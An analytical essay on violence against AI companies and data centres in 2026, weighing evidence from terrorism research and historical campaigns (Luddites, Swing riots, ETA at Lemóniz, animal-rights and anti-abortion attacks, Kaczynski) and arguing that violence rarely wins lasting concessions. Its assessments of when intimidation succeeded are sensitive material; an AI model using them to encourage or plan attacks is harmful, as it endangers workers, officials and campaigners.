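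They suggest three reasons. Harsh measures discourage people from giving police information. They also increase sympathy for the group, which helps it recruit. And voters may punish leaders who go too far, which makes policy inconsistent. Their main example is Northern Ireland. In the early 1970s Britain locked up suspects without trial, imposed curfews and deployed the army, and a wave of Catholics joined the IRA. One former member recalled deciding to come home and join the republican movement after Bloody Sunday in 1972, when British soldiers shot unarmed marchers.

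However, Daxecker and Hess cite studies in which harsh measures ended terrorist groups in Egypt, Argentina and Uruguay, and reviews of research on repression and protest have found every possible relationship between the two, including none. Repression can also split a movement, which may help the government if moderates leave and give up violence, or hurt it if the most extreme members break away and keep attacking. Daxecker and Hess therefore made no prediction about splintering. Jones and Libicki found that ordinary police work accounted for about 40% of the endings among groups that ended without splintering. Daxecker and Hess expect repression to backfire only when it fails to distinguish between a group's supporters and everyone else.

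Their main result has two weaknesses. Governments may become harsher because a group is hard to defeat, in which case the group's strength would explain both the repression and the long campaign. Daxecker and Hess controlled for group size, but they had only one estimate per group for its whole life. The finding about victories also rests on few cases, because only 21 groups won anywhere.

The study is also a poor guide to the effects of monitoring AI's opponents, because it measures repression on a five-point scale of state terror. A country scores 1 if it has a secure rule of law and does not imprison people for their views, and 4 if murder, disappearances and torture are common. Almost a third of the democracies in the data scored 4 or more. Reading people's posts, or arresting a farmer for speaking a few seconds too long at a microphone, would barely affect a country's score. The study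 supports a warning about where such measures could lead, but it is not enough to predict that they will prolong violence against AI companies.

Harm to the government doesn't necessarily mean success for the attackers, either. Suppose 100 groups end as in the table, with seven winning and 29 reaching a settlement. If repression doubled the victories to 14 but cut the settlements to 19, the number of groups getting at least something would fall from 36 to 33, and the violence would last longer. Both sides can lose, as in Uruguay, where the army defeated the Tupamaros, a left-wing guerrilla group, in 1972 and helped to end the country's democracy a year later. In Northern Ireland, repression brought recruits to the IRA, but the negotiations that ended the conflict came after Britain had shifted towards reform, and Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom.

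### How a political question becomes a security question

Securitisation begins when someone with authority describes a political dispute as a threat to the nation. If enough officials and voters accept this claim, police and intelligence agencies take over part of the issue. They work largely in secret, so outsiders find it harder to check whether the threat is real. Opponents who question the claim may then look like part of the threat.

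Some US officials have begun to treat opposition to data centres as a threat, but mainly because they link it to China. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that in June the Republican leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block data centres. Days later, Senator Tom Cotton accused a Shanghai-based American businessman of funding left-wing groups that opposed AI infrastructure on China's behalf. On 14 September, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China. Two days later, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must register with the government or risk prosecution.

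The warning did not name any protest, and Klippenstein inferred its targets from the president's posts. Foreign governments run influence campaigns, and one may be trying to exploit this issue, but that would not explain why residents in dozens of states object to noise, water use and electricity bills.

Securitisation could affect AI policy by reducing public oversight, because residents cannot challenge an intelligence bulletin they are not allowed to see. Emporia's decision to end public comment had a similar effect, though no intelligence agency was involved.

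Violence would also make international cooperation harder. A treaty like the one PauseAI wants would probably have to include China to be useful. A politician who proposes one is in a weak position if colleagues already describe limits on AI as a gift to Beijing. In July, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said of bans on new data centres, "This is how you lose the AI race."

Finally, violence would bring the government and AI companies closer together. Boguslaw reports that some advocates want the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that water and electricity systems already have. He expects this to give companies more access to federal intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. The designation could also bring security rules that companies would dislike. But a company that helps the government define threats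 to AI would be in a good position to argue that its critics are threats.

Security officials might instead decide that AI itself is the danger, and treating it as a security issue could quickly produce strict limits. This would give campaigners for a halt part of what they want, but officials would choose the limits in private and could lift them in private too.

### Could officials regulate instead?

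Violence might also lead governments to restrict AI to calm an angry public. Altman's call for "new policy" after the attack on his home and Britain's turn to reform in Northern Ireland both suggest this. Such restrictions could make sense because, in Coe and colleagues' model, a government can isolate violent people by giving their sympathisers some of what they want. ArcaMax reports that some developers have paused their plans as public meetings about data centres have grown more heated.

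It is hard to know what the developers and officials were reacting to. The Soufan Center cites Data Center Watch research that found hundreds of local groups opposing data centres in 42 states by the end of 2025, with activity accelerating in the second half of that year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that polls show most Americans are pessimistic about AI's effects. Politicians therefore had good reasons to favour restrictions before the shooting at Gibson's house. Officials also have a reason to deny that an attack influenced them, because admitting it would invite more attacks, so their statements reveal little about their motives.

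Comparing places would give better evidence of whether attacks lead to regulation. If they do, new limits should appear sooner in places that suffered an attack than in similar places with equally strong peaceful opposition. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Governments could also restrict AI development and investigate its opponents at the same time, because different bodies are responsible for each. A city council can reject a data centre that its voters dislike in the same month that a federal agency opens a file on the people who campaigned against it.

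### How suspicion could produce more violence

Lubrano warns that governments help actual extremists recruit when they treat lawful critics as extremists. A resident who goes to a council meeting, posts an angry comment and then learns that police have recorded it has reason to believe the extremists' claim that technology exists to control people. The extremists also argue that legal protest is pointless. The Counter Extremism Project reports a similar warning from the *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, that treating lawful opposition as a security threat may persuade people that peaceful channels are closed.

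Nobody has tested this argument on AI's opponents. Its first step is plausible, and the history of Northern Ireland supports it, but the British army's conduct there was far harsher than anything AI's opponents have faced. Most people who learn that police have read their posts will be annoyed and do nothing. But Lubrano's argument requires only a few to react differently, and a few people have carried out the attacks so far. Companies may also add to the danger. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can leave people feeling desperate.

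Police cannot ignore online threats, since the man accused of attacking Altman's house had written about his fears beforehand. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts look for a specific target and signs of preparation, rather than opposition to AI alone. It also recommends that officials disclose data centres' energy and water use and give residents a real right of appeal. These measures would help peaceful opponents even if they prevented no violence.

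Police also depend on other campaigners for warnings. Daxecker and Hess cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain in which people who believed that Muslims faced discrimination were less willing to alert police to threats. The same could happen in online forums about AI risk. The accused man asked in Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, so its members saw a possible warning sign before the police did. Members who expect police to treat their whole forum as suspect will be less likely to report such signs.

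## When has violence against a technology or industry won concessions?

None of the datasets on violence isolates campaigns against a single industry, so the closest evidence comes from historical cases. In six well-known cases from Britain, Spain and the United States, people attacked a machine, a power plant, a line of research, a medical service, or technology in general.

### Machine-breaking in England

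The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many did not object to machinery itself. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, stocking-makers had used knitting frames for generations. They wanted employers to raise pay, stop making shoddy goods that lowered prices, and stop hiring untrained workers, and they broke the frames of those who refused. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth-finishers wanted to get rid of new machines that did their job.

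The Nottinghamshire workers won some concessions by breaking machines. The historian E. P. Thompson found that by early 1812 most of the merchants who ordered the stockings had agreed to pay more, and that wages had risen by as much as two shillings a week. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this method "collective bargaining by riot". The law banned trade unions at the time, so workers had few other ways to bargain.

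Parliament responded in 1812 by making it a capital offence to destroy a stocking frame. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The stocking-makers had also petitioned peacefully for a law on pay and quality. Their bill passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it after months of attacks. The Lords also disliked regulating trade, so nobody can say whether the violence caused the bill's defeat.

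The gains did not last. Pay in the stocking trade fell again after the Napoleonic Wars, and another round of attacks in 1816 did not restore it. According to a count Thompson cites, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817.

Farm labourers had more success in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income until farmers began buying threshing machines. In the "Captain Swing" riots, named after the fictitious leader whose name was signed on threatening letters, labourers demanded higher wages and an end to the machines. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

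Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They counted the machines in 9,674 parishes from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without. To rule out other explanations, they used soil as a natural experiment, because early threshers were profitable only for wheat and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. On average, parishes with only heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer machines and 0.214 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil, so each machine seems to have caused about 6.5 riots (0.214 ÷ 0.033).

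A direct comparison of parishes gives only about 0.4 riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth blame much of the gap between this and the soil estimate on machines missing from their records, since advertisements had mentioned a thresher in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. The soil estimate could also be too high if clay affected unrest other than through the machines, although clay did not predict unrest before 1830. Either way, the machines clearly provoked riots, but neither estimate measures whether rioting won concessions.

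The Swing riots of 1830, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines, won some concessions. Some farmers raised wages on the spot, and magistrates in parts of Norfolk advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary told magistrates everywhere not to make such concessions. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and they judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the nineteenth century. However, hand labour was so cheap that many southern farmers gained little from the machines and gave them up easily, and steam-powered threshers spread in the following decades. The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences. Most were commuted, but 19 people were hanged and nearly 500 were transported to Australia.

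### A reform that went to other people

The Swing riots may also have helped to bring about a much larger change, the extension of the vote to more property owners. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830. The Whig party wanted to extend the vote, and it won a solid majority in the 1831 election, which was in effect a referendum on this plan.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Reformers gained more seats between the elections of 1830 and 1831 where there had been more riots nearby. By the simplest method, the riots explain about half of the reformers' overall gain. Other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain all of it. One of these uses travel time from the village in Kent from which the riots spread, which helps predict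 where they happened because they spread along the roads. Riots did not predict the 1830 result, which came before most of them took place. Aidt and Franck conclude that nearby violence persuaded voters to accept reform to prevent a revolution.

Rural riots seem to have moved members of Parliament less than voters. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831, when the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Unrest in the countryside around a member's constituency made no difference to his vote, perhaps because most members did not live in the places they represented. Violence in towns made some difference, and petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. With a majority of one, even a small influence could have decided the result.

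The labourers who rioted gained little from this. The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate but did not give them the vote, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief much harsher. The Whigs had wanted reform long before the riots, and their government suppressed the rioters. So violence probably helped to win a national reform, but it was not the one the rioters had asked for, and it benefited their social superiors.

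### Lemóniz: the strongest case for violence

In 1972 the Spanish utility Iberduero began building two nuclear reactors at Lemóniz, less than 40 kilometres from Bilbao. They were the first of six planned for the Basque coast, none of which ever produced electricity. ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, demanded that the company dismantle the plant and killed people who worked on it. The case is a good starting point for the argument that violence can stop a technology.

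The opposition began peacefully. Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara (2021), in *Controversia nuclear en España*, date the first local commission against a Basque reactor to May 1974. A wider campaign for a "non-nuclear Basque coast" followed and drew well over 100,000 people to a march in Bilbao in 1977. In February 1978 more than 1,000 people filled a church to hear engineers debate the campaigners. The engineers said the region produced less than half of the electricity it used, while the campaigners said the plant was unsafe and too many people lived nearby.

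ETA began attacking the site in 1977. A bomb killed two workers in 1978, and another killed a third in 1979. In early 1981 ETA kidnapped and killed the plant's chief engineer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*, the plant was almost finished by then, and the killing stopped all work. Employees stayed away under threat until the spring of 1982.

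The Basque and Spanish governments then agreed to run the project through public companies. On 5 May 1982, the day the companies' boards first met, ETA killed the project's director. Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* records that a Basque government spokesman insisted nobody would stop the project, but the workforce had scattered and construction never restarted. Iberduero had spent 200 billion pesetas over ten years. In September the Spanish government took control of the site by decree. The Socialists won the national election the following month, and their 1984 energy plan cancelled Lemóniz along with other reactors.

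Each explanation has a good argument behind it. The killings halted the work twice because the staff would not return. Without them, Iberduero might well have started the first reactor before the Socialists took office, and governments seldom abandon a working power station. Spain also completed some unfinished plants. The American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History* lists a reactor at Cofrentes that joined the grid in 1984 and another at Vandellós in 1987.

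But Spain also cancelled reactors that ETA had never touched. WISE's *25 Years ago*, by an anti-nuclear group, counts seven cancelled reactors, including the two at Lemóniz and two at Valdecaballeros in the south-west that were also well advanced. The government had planned for far more electricity than the country turned out to need, and the utilities were deep in debt. Apart from three reactors that had been running since about 1970, Spain finished only seven, so half of the remaining fourteen were cancelled. The two Lemóniz reactors stood on the same site and would probably have shared the same fate, so the chance of both being cancelled would have been about one in two even if ETA's killings had made no difference. The pattern of cancellations is therefore no evidence that the killings were decisive.

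Politics also favoured a halt. Vélez (2025) notes that the Communists, the Basque Socialists and two left-wing nationalist parties all wanted construction to stop, while an alliance of conservative parties called finishing the plant a priority in the 1982 election. The Socialists won that election, and their Basque branch already opposed the plant. WISE exaggerates in saying that all political parties supported the anti-nuclear movement, because the Basque government was trying to save the project.

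ETA probably determined when work stopped, while the economics and the change of government kept it from restarting. The state did not give in after the second killing, and took over the plant four months later. Years of peaceful protest had also made the plant a liability to any politician who might have revived it. Fernández and colleagues take a similar view, that ETA's intervention and the transition to democracy after Franco's dictatorship reinforced the decision. Violence mattered here, but in a country that was about to abandon other reactors anyway.

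ETA killed five people who worked on the plant, and a bomb left at an Iberduero shop in 1982 badly injured a child. López Romo (2025), in *El abrazo del oso* ("The Bear Hug"), interviewed 16 leading anti-nuclear activists and argues that ETA's apparent support suffocated the movement. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that after the chief engineer's death, part of the movement drew closer to ETA while others joined the public outcry, which included a strike against the group. Much of the movement ended up inside Herri Batasuna, the party closest to ETA. ETA dissolved in 2018 without coming near its main goal of Basque independence.

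### Animal research in Britain and the United States

British animal rights campaigners wanted an end to all experiments on animals, and some attacked or threatened the people involved. Their clearest victories were at single sites. In January 2004 Cambridge University dropped its plan for a primate research laboratory, saying that costs had risen too far, partly because of delays and the security the building would need. The local council had refused planning permission, partly because the police feared disruptive protests, but the government had overruled the council two months earlier. In 2005 a farm in Staffordshire stopped breeding guinea pigs for laboratories after years of harassment, which included the theft of a relative's remains from a churchyard.

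The costs of protection could therefore tip a decision, but they did not always. Oxford University was building an animal laboratory at the same time. Its contractor quit in 2004 after threats, and work stopped for more than a year. The government backed the university, hundreds of students and scientists marched in favour of the laboratory, and it opened in 2008. Because the Cambridge and Oxford projects ended differently, neither case alone shows whether intimidation works.

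The longest campaign tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. It began in 1999, two years after a television documentary showed staff mistreating dogs. Most supporters protested lawfully, but others sent threats and damaged property, and attackers beat the managing director outside his home in 2001. The campaigners' pressure on the company's banks, insurers and customers came close to succeeding. When commercial firms withdrew, the British government gave the company a bank account at the Bank of England and insurance through a government department. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing at the last moment. But the company survived, and it merged with another firm in 2015, after the campaign had ended.

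Both countries then passed laws protecting the industry. A British act of 2005 made it a crime to interfere with the business relationships of animal research organisations, and in 2009 a court jailed seven leading campaigners for between four and eleven years. The United States passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, the same year a court convicted six American campaigners against Huntingdon, along with their organisation. Threats still persuaded some people to give up animal research, including a neuroscientist in Los Angeles who announced in 2006 that he was ending his work on primates because he feared for his family.

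None of this reduced animal research overall. The number of procedures in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 4.1 million in 2012, mostly because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice. Cambridge kept working with monkeys in its existing laboratories.

### Attacks on American abortion clinics

The best measurements of what happens to a service after an attack come from abortion. Between 1973 and 2003, opponents of abortion carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, chemical attacks and murders against American providers. They wanted to end abortion altogether, so any fall in the number of abortions would be progress for them.

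Jacobson and Royer (2010), in *Aftershocks*, compared counties before and after their first serious attack on an abortion clinic with counties that had no attack at the time. In the attacked counties, the number of providers per person fell by 6–9% and the abortion rate fell by 8–9%, and both effects lasted for years. The decline was mainly among medium-sized clinics (400 to 999 abortions a year), whose numbers dropped by about a third. The largest clinics stayed open, perhaps because they could afford repairs and guards.

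Fear seems to explain more of the decline than property damage does. Costlier attacks did not cause larger declines, and the decline after a murder or attempted murder was nearly ten times the average, although murders destroy little property. That figure rests on only three cases, and Jacobson and Royer warn against reading much into it.

Most of the women affected went elsewhere for abortions. The rate of abortions performed outside hospitals fell by 3.85 per 1,000 women in attacked counties and rose by the equivalent of 2.5 in counties within 50 miles, which offsets about 65% of the loss. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a full offset. Birth data also indicate that most women went elsewhere. Births among women from attacked counties rose by about 1% seven to eleven months after an attack, then returned to normal. That is about 5,700 extra births, compared with 46,000 to 70,000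 fewer abortions in those counties in the first year.

This method works only if attackers did not choose times when abortion was already declining locally. Jacobson and Royer found no build-up of local news about abortion before attacks, and the timing of the rise in births closely matches the attacks. A more serious problem is that they compared attacked counties with other counties, so they would miss any nationwide effect, such as medical students everywhere becoming less willing to perform abortions after a doctor's murder in one state. Abortion and provider rates did fall nationally from the 1980s, for reasons that remain in dispute.

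The federal government sided with the providers. The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act of 1994 made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people reaching a clinic, and several states passed similar laws (Feminist Campus, *What You Need to Know*). This protection depends on who enforces it. According to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*, President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the act, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the act for clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances".

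The attackers' larger aim eventually advanced in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and many states then banned it. Opponents of abortion had worked towards this through elections, judicial appointments and lawsuits for almost 50 years. According to Ms. Magazine's *‘Barrage of Harassment, Intimidation and Violent Attacks’ on Abortion Clinics* (2025), the bans closed many clinics, but providers still reported 1,199 violent incidents in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of them threats of death or harm. The legal victory shows that a movement can win despite a violent fringe, but it gives no sign that the fringe helped, since the most violent years were long past.

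### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down industrial society, sent or planted 16 bombs over 17 years. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay. The US attorney general and the head of the FBI recommended publishing it, and in September *The Washington Post* printed it, sharing the cost with *The New York Times*.

This was a real concession, and it ended his campaign. His brother recognised the manifesto's ideas and style, the family contacted the FBI, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. No government changed its technology policy because of him, and no sizeable movement ever supported him. He did win readers, and police say they included the man arrested in Rome in April 2026.

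### The six cases side by side

| | What violence may have helped to win | Did it last? | Mass movement alongside? | Did the activity move elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Local: higher pay in Nottinghamshire | No, pay fell within a few years | Yes, local workers and petitioners | No, the machines spread in the same areas |
| Swing riots | Local: higher wages, fewer threshing machines; national: votes for other people | The machines returned; the voting reform lasted | Yes, the rioters themselves and a separate campaign for reform | No, farmers went back to threshing by hand |
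| Lemóniz | Local: one plant abandoned, later part of a national moratorium | Yes | Yes, very large | Partly, Spain finished reactors in other regions |
| Animal research | Local: one laboratory cancelled, one farm closed | Yes, at those sites | Yes, mostly lawful | Yes, to other laboratories |
| Abortion clinics | Local: fewer providers | For several years at least | Yes, mostly lawful | Mostly, to nearby counties |
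| Kaczynski | Publication of an essay, no change of policy | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |

Violence seems to have won most from those who had to bear the harm themselves, such as a stocking merchant, a farmer, a building contractor or a small clinic. They could end the danger by giving way, and often somebody else took over the work. National governments instead sent troops or, in three of the six cases, passed new laws against the attackers' methods. The two national changes in the table, the Reform Act and the Spanish moratorium, both had strong support from other groups.

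Six cases can't support a stronger conclusion than that. Even if three in ten such campaigns won a national restriction through violence alone, a random sample of six would include no such victory 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). These six are also famous cases rather than a random sample, which makes them weaker evidence.

### Why people remember the successes

Judging from memory can greatly overstate how often violence against an industry succeeds. Suppose 200 small violent campaigns have attacked some industry, and ten of them, or 5%, got what they wanted. People might remember eight of the ten successes, because an abandoned power station or a cancelled laboratory is memorable, but only 19 of the 190 failures, because most failures end with a few arrests and a paragraph in a local newspaper. They would then remember 27 campaigns, eight of them successful, and estimate a success rate of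 30%, six times the true figure. Abrahms worked from an official list of groups to avoid this mistake, but no such list exists for attacks on industries.

The bias can also make violence look less effective than it was. Kaczynski is famous because he killed people and hid for so long, although he achieved nothing. Some successes leave no trace, because a company that drops a plan out of fear has no reason to announce it. Overall, the remembered cases probably still make violence look too effective. Although no one has counted, unpublicised failures, such as a break-in that delays nothing, must be far more common than unannounced concessions.

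People can also credit violence alone for a success because they forget what else was happening at the time. López Romo writes that activists who joined ETA and a smaller armed group after 1978 believed that violence had won the amnesty of 1977, which freed political prisoners from the Franco years, and expected it to win more. They were leaving out the largest wave of protest Spain had seen in decades. Spain lost 110 million working hours to strikes in 1976, eleven times as many as the year before, and demonstrators had been demanding an amnesty.

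## Do these findings carry over to AI?

When attacks closed a laboratory or a clinic, much of the work continued elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expects the same to happen with AI development. He published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) after the firebombing of Altman's house to persuade people who fear AI as he does that private violence could not save them.

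### Would AI development just move elsewhere?

Yudkowsky argues that losing a particular person or company would not make anyone safer. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Moving the work abroad would not help either, because he thinks a superhuman AI built in Iceland could kill people everywhere.

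He contrasts this with causes in which partial success helps. Preventing one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but stopping 5% of AI research would only postpone the danger, and by less than 5%, because research speed does not rise in proportion to the number of researchers. If, for illustration, it rises with the square root of that number and superhuman AI is five years away, permanently losing 5% of researchers would slow the work by about 2.5% and delay superhuman AI by about seven weeks. The delay would be shorter if companies hired replacements.

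Attacks on an AI company may send its customers to rivals. After attacks on American abortion clinics, most of the women affected travelled to nearby counties for abortions. AI customers could switch without leaving home, because AI companies sell their services over the internet.

But Yudkowsky's argument applies only to people who fear a worldwide danger. A resident who objects to noise gets what they want if the data centre goes to another state, and Yudkowsky accepts that a state ban may keep electricity cheaper in that state for a while. His argument therefore doesn't show that intimidation fails in local disputes, where violence has had most of its successes.

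It also leaves open whether an attack that fails to stop AI could still push governments towards a treaty. Yudkowsky thinks it would push them away from one, because movements that turn violent lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. He cites statistics on the success of nonviolent movements, but these are weaker support than he implies, because they mostly cover attempts to change a government or a border and the size of nonviolence's advantage is in dispute. The studies of public opinion in Barcelona and of the 1968 election are more relevant to his claim.

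His other evidence is the control of nuclear weapons. After 1945, governments built a system to limit their spread, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite their hostility. People who feared nuclear war did not attack the owners of uranium mines. This shows that rivals can agree to restrict a dangerous technology without private violence. However, governments owned the weapons and had seen what they did to two cities, whereas private companies develop AI and many officials doubt that it could kill everyone. The main treaty also opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. People who expect superhuman AI within a few years think there is less time than that.

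Yudkowsky also describes supporters of faster AI development who, before and after the April attacks, goaded their opponents online to commit violence. He infers that they expect violence to help their side. That may be true of some of them, but people also taunt each other for fun, and the taunters could be wrong about who would benefit.

### Lawful and unlawful force

The treaty Yudkowsky wants would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He says openly that this would rest on force, and in a 2023 article for *Time* he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Shapira, a podcast host who shares his fears, debated these words with the AI engineer John Alioto after the attack on Altman's property. Alioto called them violent rhetoric that had helped bring about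 the moment. Shapira thinks people can act as if the danger is urgent without calling for lawless violence.

Yudkowsky argues that lawful force differs from violence by individuals because people can predict it and avoid it. Anyone can learn a law and obey it, but nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might attack them. One reader objected that states also use force unpredictably, and that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king had broken, whatever its official standing. The objection is a fair warning against trusting every government, but it does little to justify firing at a councillor's door at night, because the shooter is not enforcing any norm that the councillor could have known about and followed.

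### Would attacks make safety work harder?

Other opponents of violence who fear AI say that AI companies and governments have far more force than campaigners, who would be at a disadvantage in a physical fight. Sceptics reply that small cells have often held out against powerful states. Both are right, since in Fortna's study, rebels who used terrorism survived longer but still failed to win.

They also expect AI companies to cut off outsiders who raise concerns. People who worry about AI now talk to company staff, test some models before release and sometimes persuade employees. After an attack, a company might cancel outside audits, treat worried employees as security risks and promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy. These responses are plausible, and Anthropic's monitoring of activists shows that companies do watch their critics. But no company appears to have announced ending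 an audit because of the April attacks, and nothing published links the attacks to a change in who runs AI companies.

More evidence supports the prediction of a crackdown, but part of that crackdown, such as the police monitoring in Philadelphia that Sledge and Biddle uncovered, began before the April attacks.

### Does believing in extinction imply violence?

Some critics say that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would attack AI companies, so people who claim to expect it but don't attack must be insincere. Others think the belief is sincere and therefore dangerous. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, technology investor Garry Tan calls the firebombing the predictable endpoint of an ideology and describes the accused man as a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* argues that the belief puts no logical limit on what its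 holders could justify, and asks what they will do if democracy proves too slow.

The argument has three steps:

1. Campaigners believe that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. People who believe this should do whatever lowers the risk.
3. Violence lowers the risk.

Yudkowsky complains that people who use the argument take the third step for granted. He compares attacking an AI company to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however certain the diagnosis was. This comparison makes his case too easily, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI company does help to build AI. One of his readers suggested a better comparison, to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer because he associates them with the disease, but who has not worked out whether destroying them would help.

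The third step has to hold on balance, after counting every effect of an attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone without a treaty and no chance with one, and that a treaty has a 10% chance of happening. The total risk is then 45% (0.5 × 0.9). An attack that cut the chance of a treaty to 8% would raise the risk to 46%. For someone who put the danger without a treaty at 90%, the same attack would raise the risk from 81% to 82.8%. The more likely someone thinks extinction is without a treaty, the more harm they should expect from an attack that makes a treaty less likely. Their belief could justify an attack only if the attack made a treaty more likely, and none of the evidence on lone attackers suggests that it would.

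Some online critics add that a person who is certain of extinction should try anything with the slightest chance of success. But someone who is literally certain must think that nothing will work, including violence. Anyone less certain sees some chance of survival, which violence could reduce.

The argument would also apply to AI executives. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet nobody concludes that they ought to attack their own companies. A critic could answer that the executives think the risk is small or that they can manage it, so the comparison with executives works better against people who object to all talk of extinction than against those who object to very high estimates.

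An online post, *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, explains why the argument in its title appeals to people. The writer believes that AI could cause extinction but does nothing violent, and so knows from experience that the inference is wrong. The writer thinks the argument comes from distrusting ideas that push people to drastic action, a sensible habit that leads to the wrong conclusion here.

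A belief can still cause violence that it doesn't justify. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti Tech Violence* points to Theodore Kaczynski, who thought he was saving humanity from disaster, and argues that fear of the end can lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. This is a stronger criticism than the claim about logic, and careful language is a reasonable response. Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and do ask, but that no movement can prevent every act by a disturbed person. He adds that society shouldn't stop discussing a serious danger because such a person might react badly.

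### Why people should distrust their own calculations

Many opponents of violence don't think the question should depend on a calculation of its effects. The blogger nablatheta writes in *Terrorism is bad actually* that people throughout history have believed they were saving the world, and some were right. If all of them had used force, the strongest would win disputes, and the courts and elections that let weak people win would collapse. Society therefore punishes people who break the rule against force, partly by turning against their cause, which helps explain why violence tends to fail.

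A person who has reasoned their way to an attack has grounds to doubt that reasoning. They would have to be right about the danger, the attack's effect on dozens of other people's decisions, and the lack of a better option. A mistake about any of these leads to the same irreversible harm, and the person may be unable to notice the mistake. The man accused of firebombing Altman's house was in acute psychosis at the time, according to his lawyer.

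The more people consider violence, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly conclude that it would help. If 200 frightened people each consider it independently, and each has a 1% chance of making that mistake, there is an 87% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever makes the worst mistake decides for everyone. An absolute rule against violence protects the group even if most of its members reason well.

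This reply doesn't apply in every case, because almost everyone accepts some political violence, such as armed resistance to a dictatorship. But citizens of a democracy can speak, sue and vote, and the campaign for AI limits is doing well by those means.

### Arguments that violence might help

Attention helps little-known causes, but AI was already a common subject of bills, town meetings and newspaper articles before April 2026. A few online commenters say that attacks draw attention to the danger, though attacks also draw attention to the attacker, just as coverage of violent protests in the 1960s drew attention to the violent protesters.

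Others say that a separate violent faction need not taint the mainstream, and cite radical environmentalists, who they think did little harm to ordinary climate campaigners. The research on radical flanks supports them only where the public can see a separate radical group. With no such group to point to, Tan placed the accused man in PauseAI. Environmentalists' reputation also suffered somewhat, since a small number of arsons and other acts of sabotage were enough to make "ecoterrorist" a familiar word.

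Perhaps the hardest objection comes from a reader who broadly agrees with nablatheta's essay. If someone thinks that international cooperation is hopeless and disaster is close, the reader asks, could violence at least give people another month or two of normal life? But violence does not become more effective because law is hopeless. To delay AI by two months, an attacker would need to slow companies in several countries at once, which would mean recruiting many people in secret. Governments can negotiate a treaty openly and build up to it through smaller laws, so a treaty may be easier, though both would be very difficult. The attacker would also be certain to harm people, for a small and doubtful delay.

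The same reader finds it uncomfortable that peaceful conduct takes extra reasoning beyond a fear of AI. That seems right, so campaign groups have reason to explain their commitment to nonviolence instead of assuming it. nablatheta describes Stop AI, without naming it, as entirely consistent on nonviolence. That is true of its official statements, but its co-founder Sam Kirchner had reportedly spoken of abandoning nonviolence.

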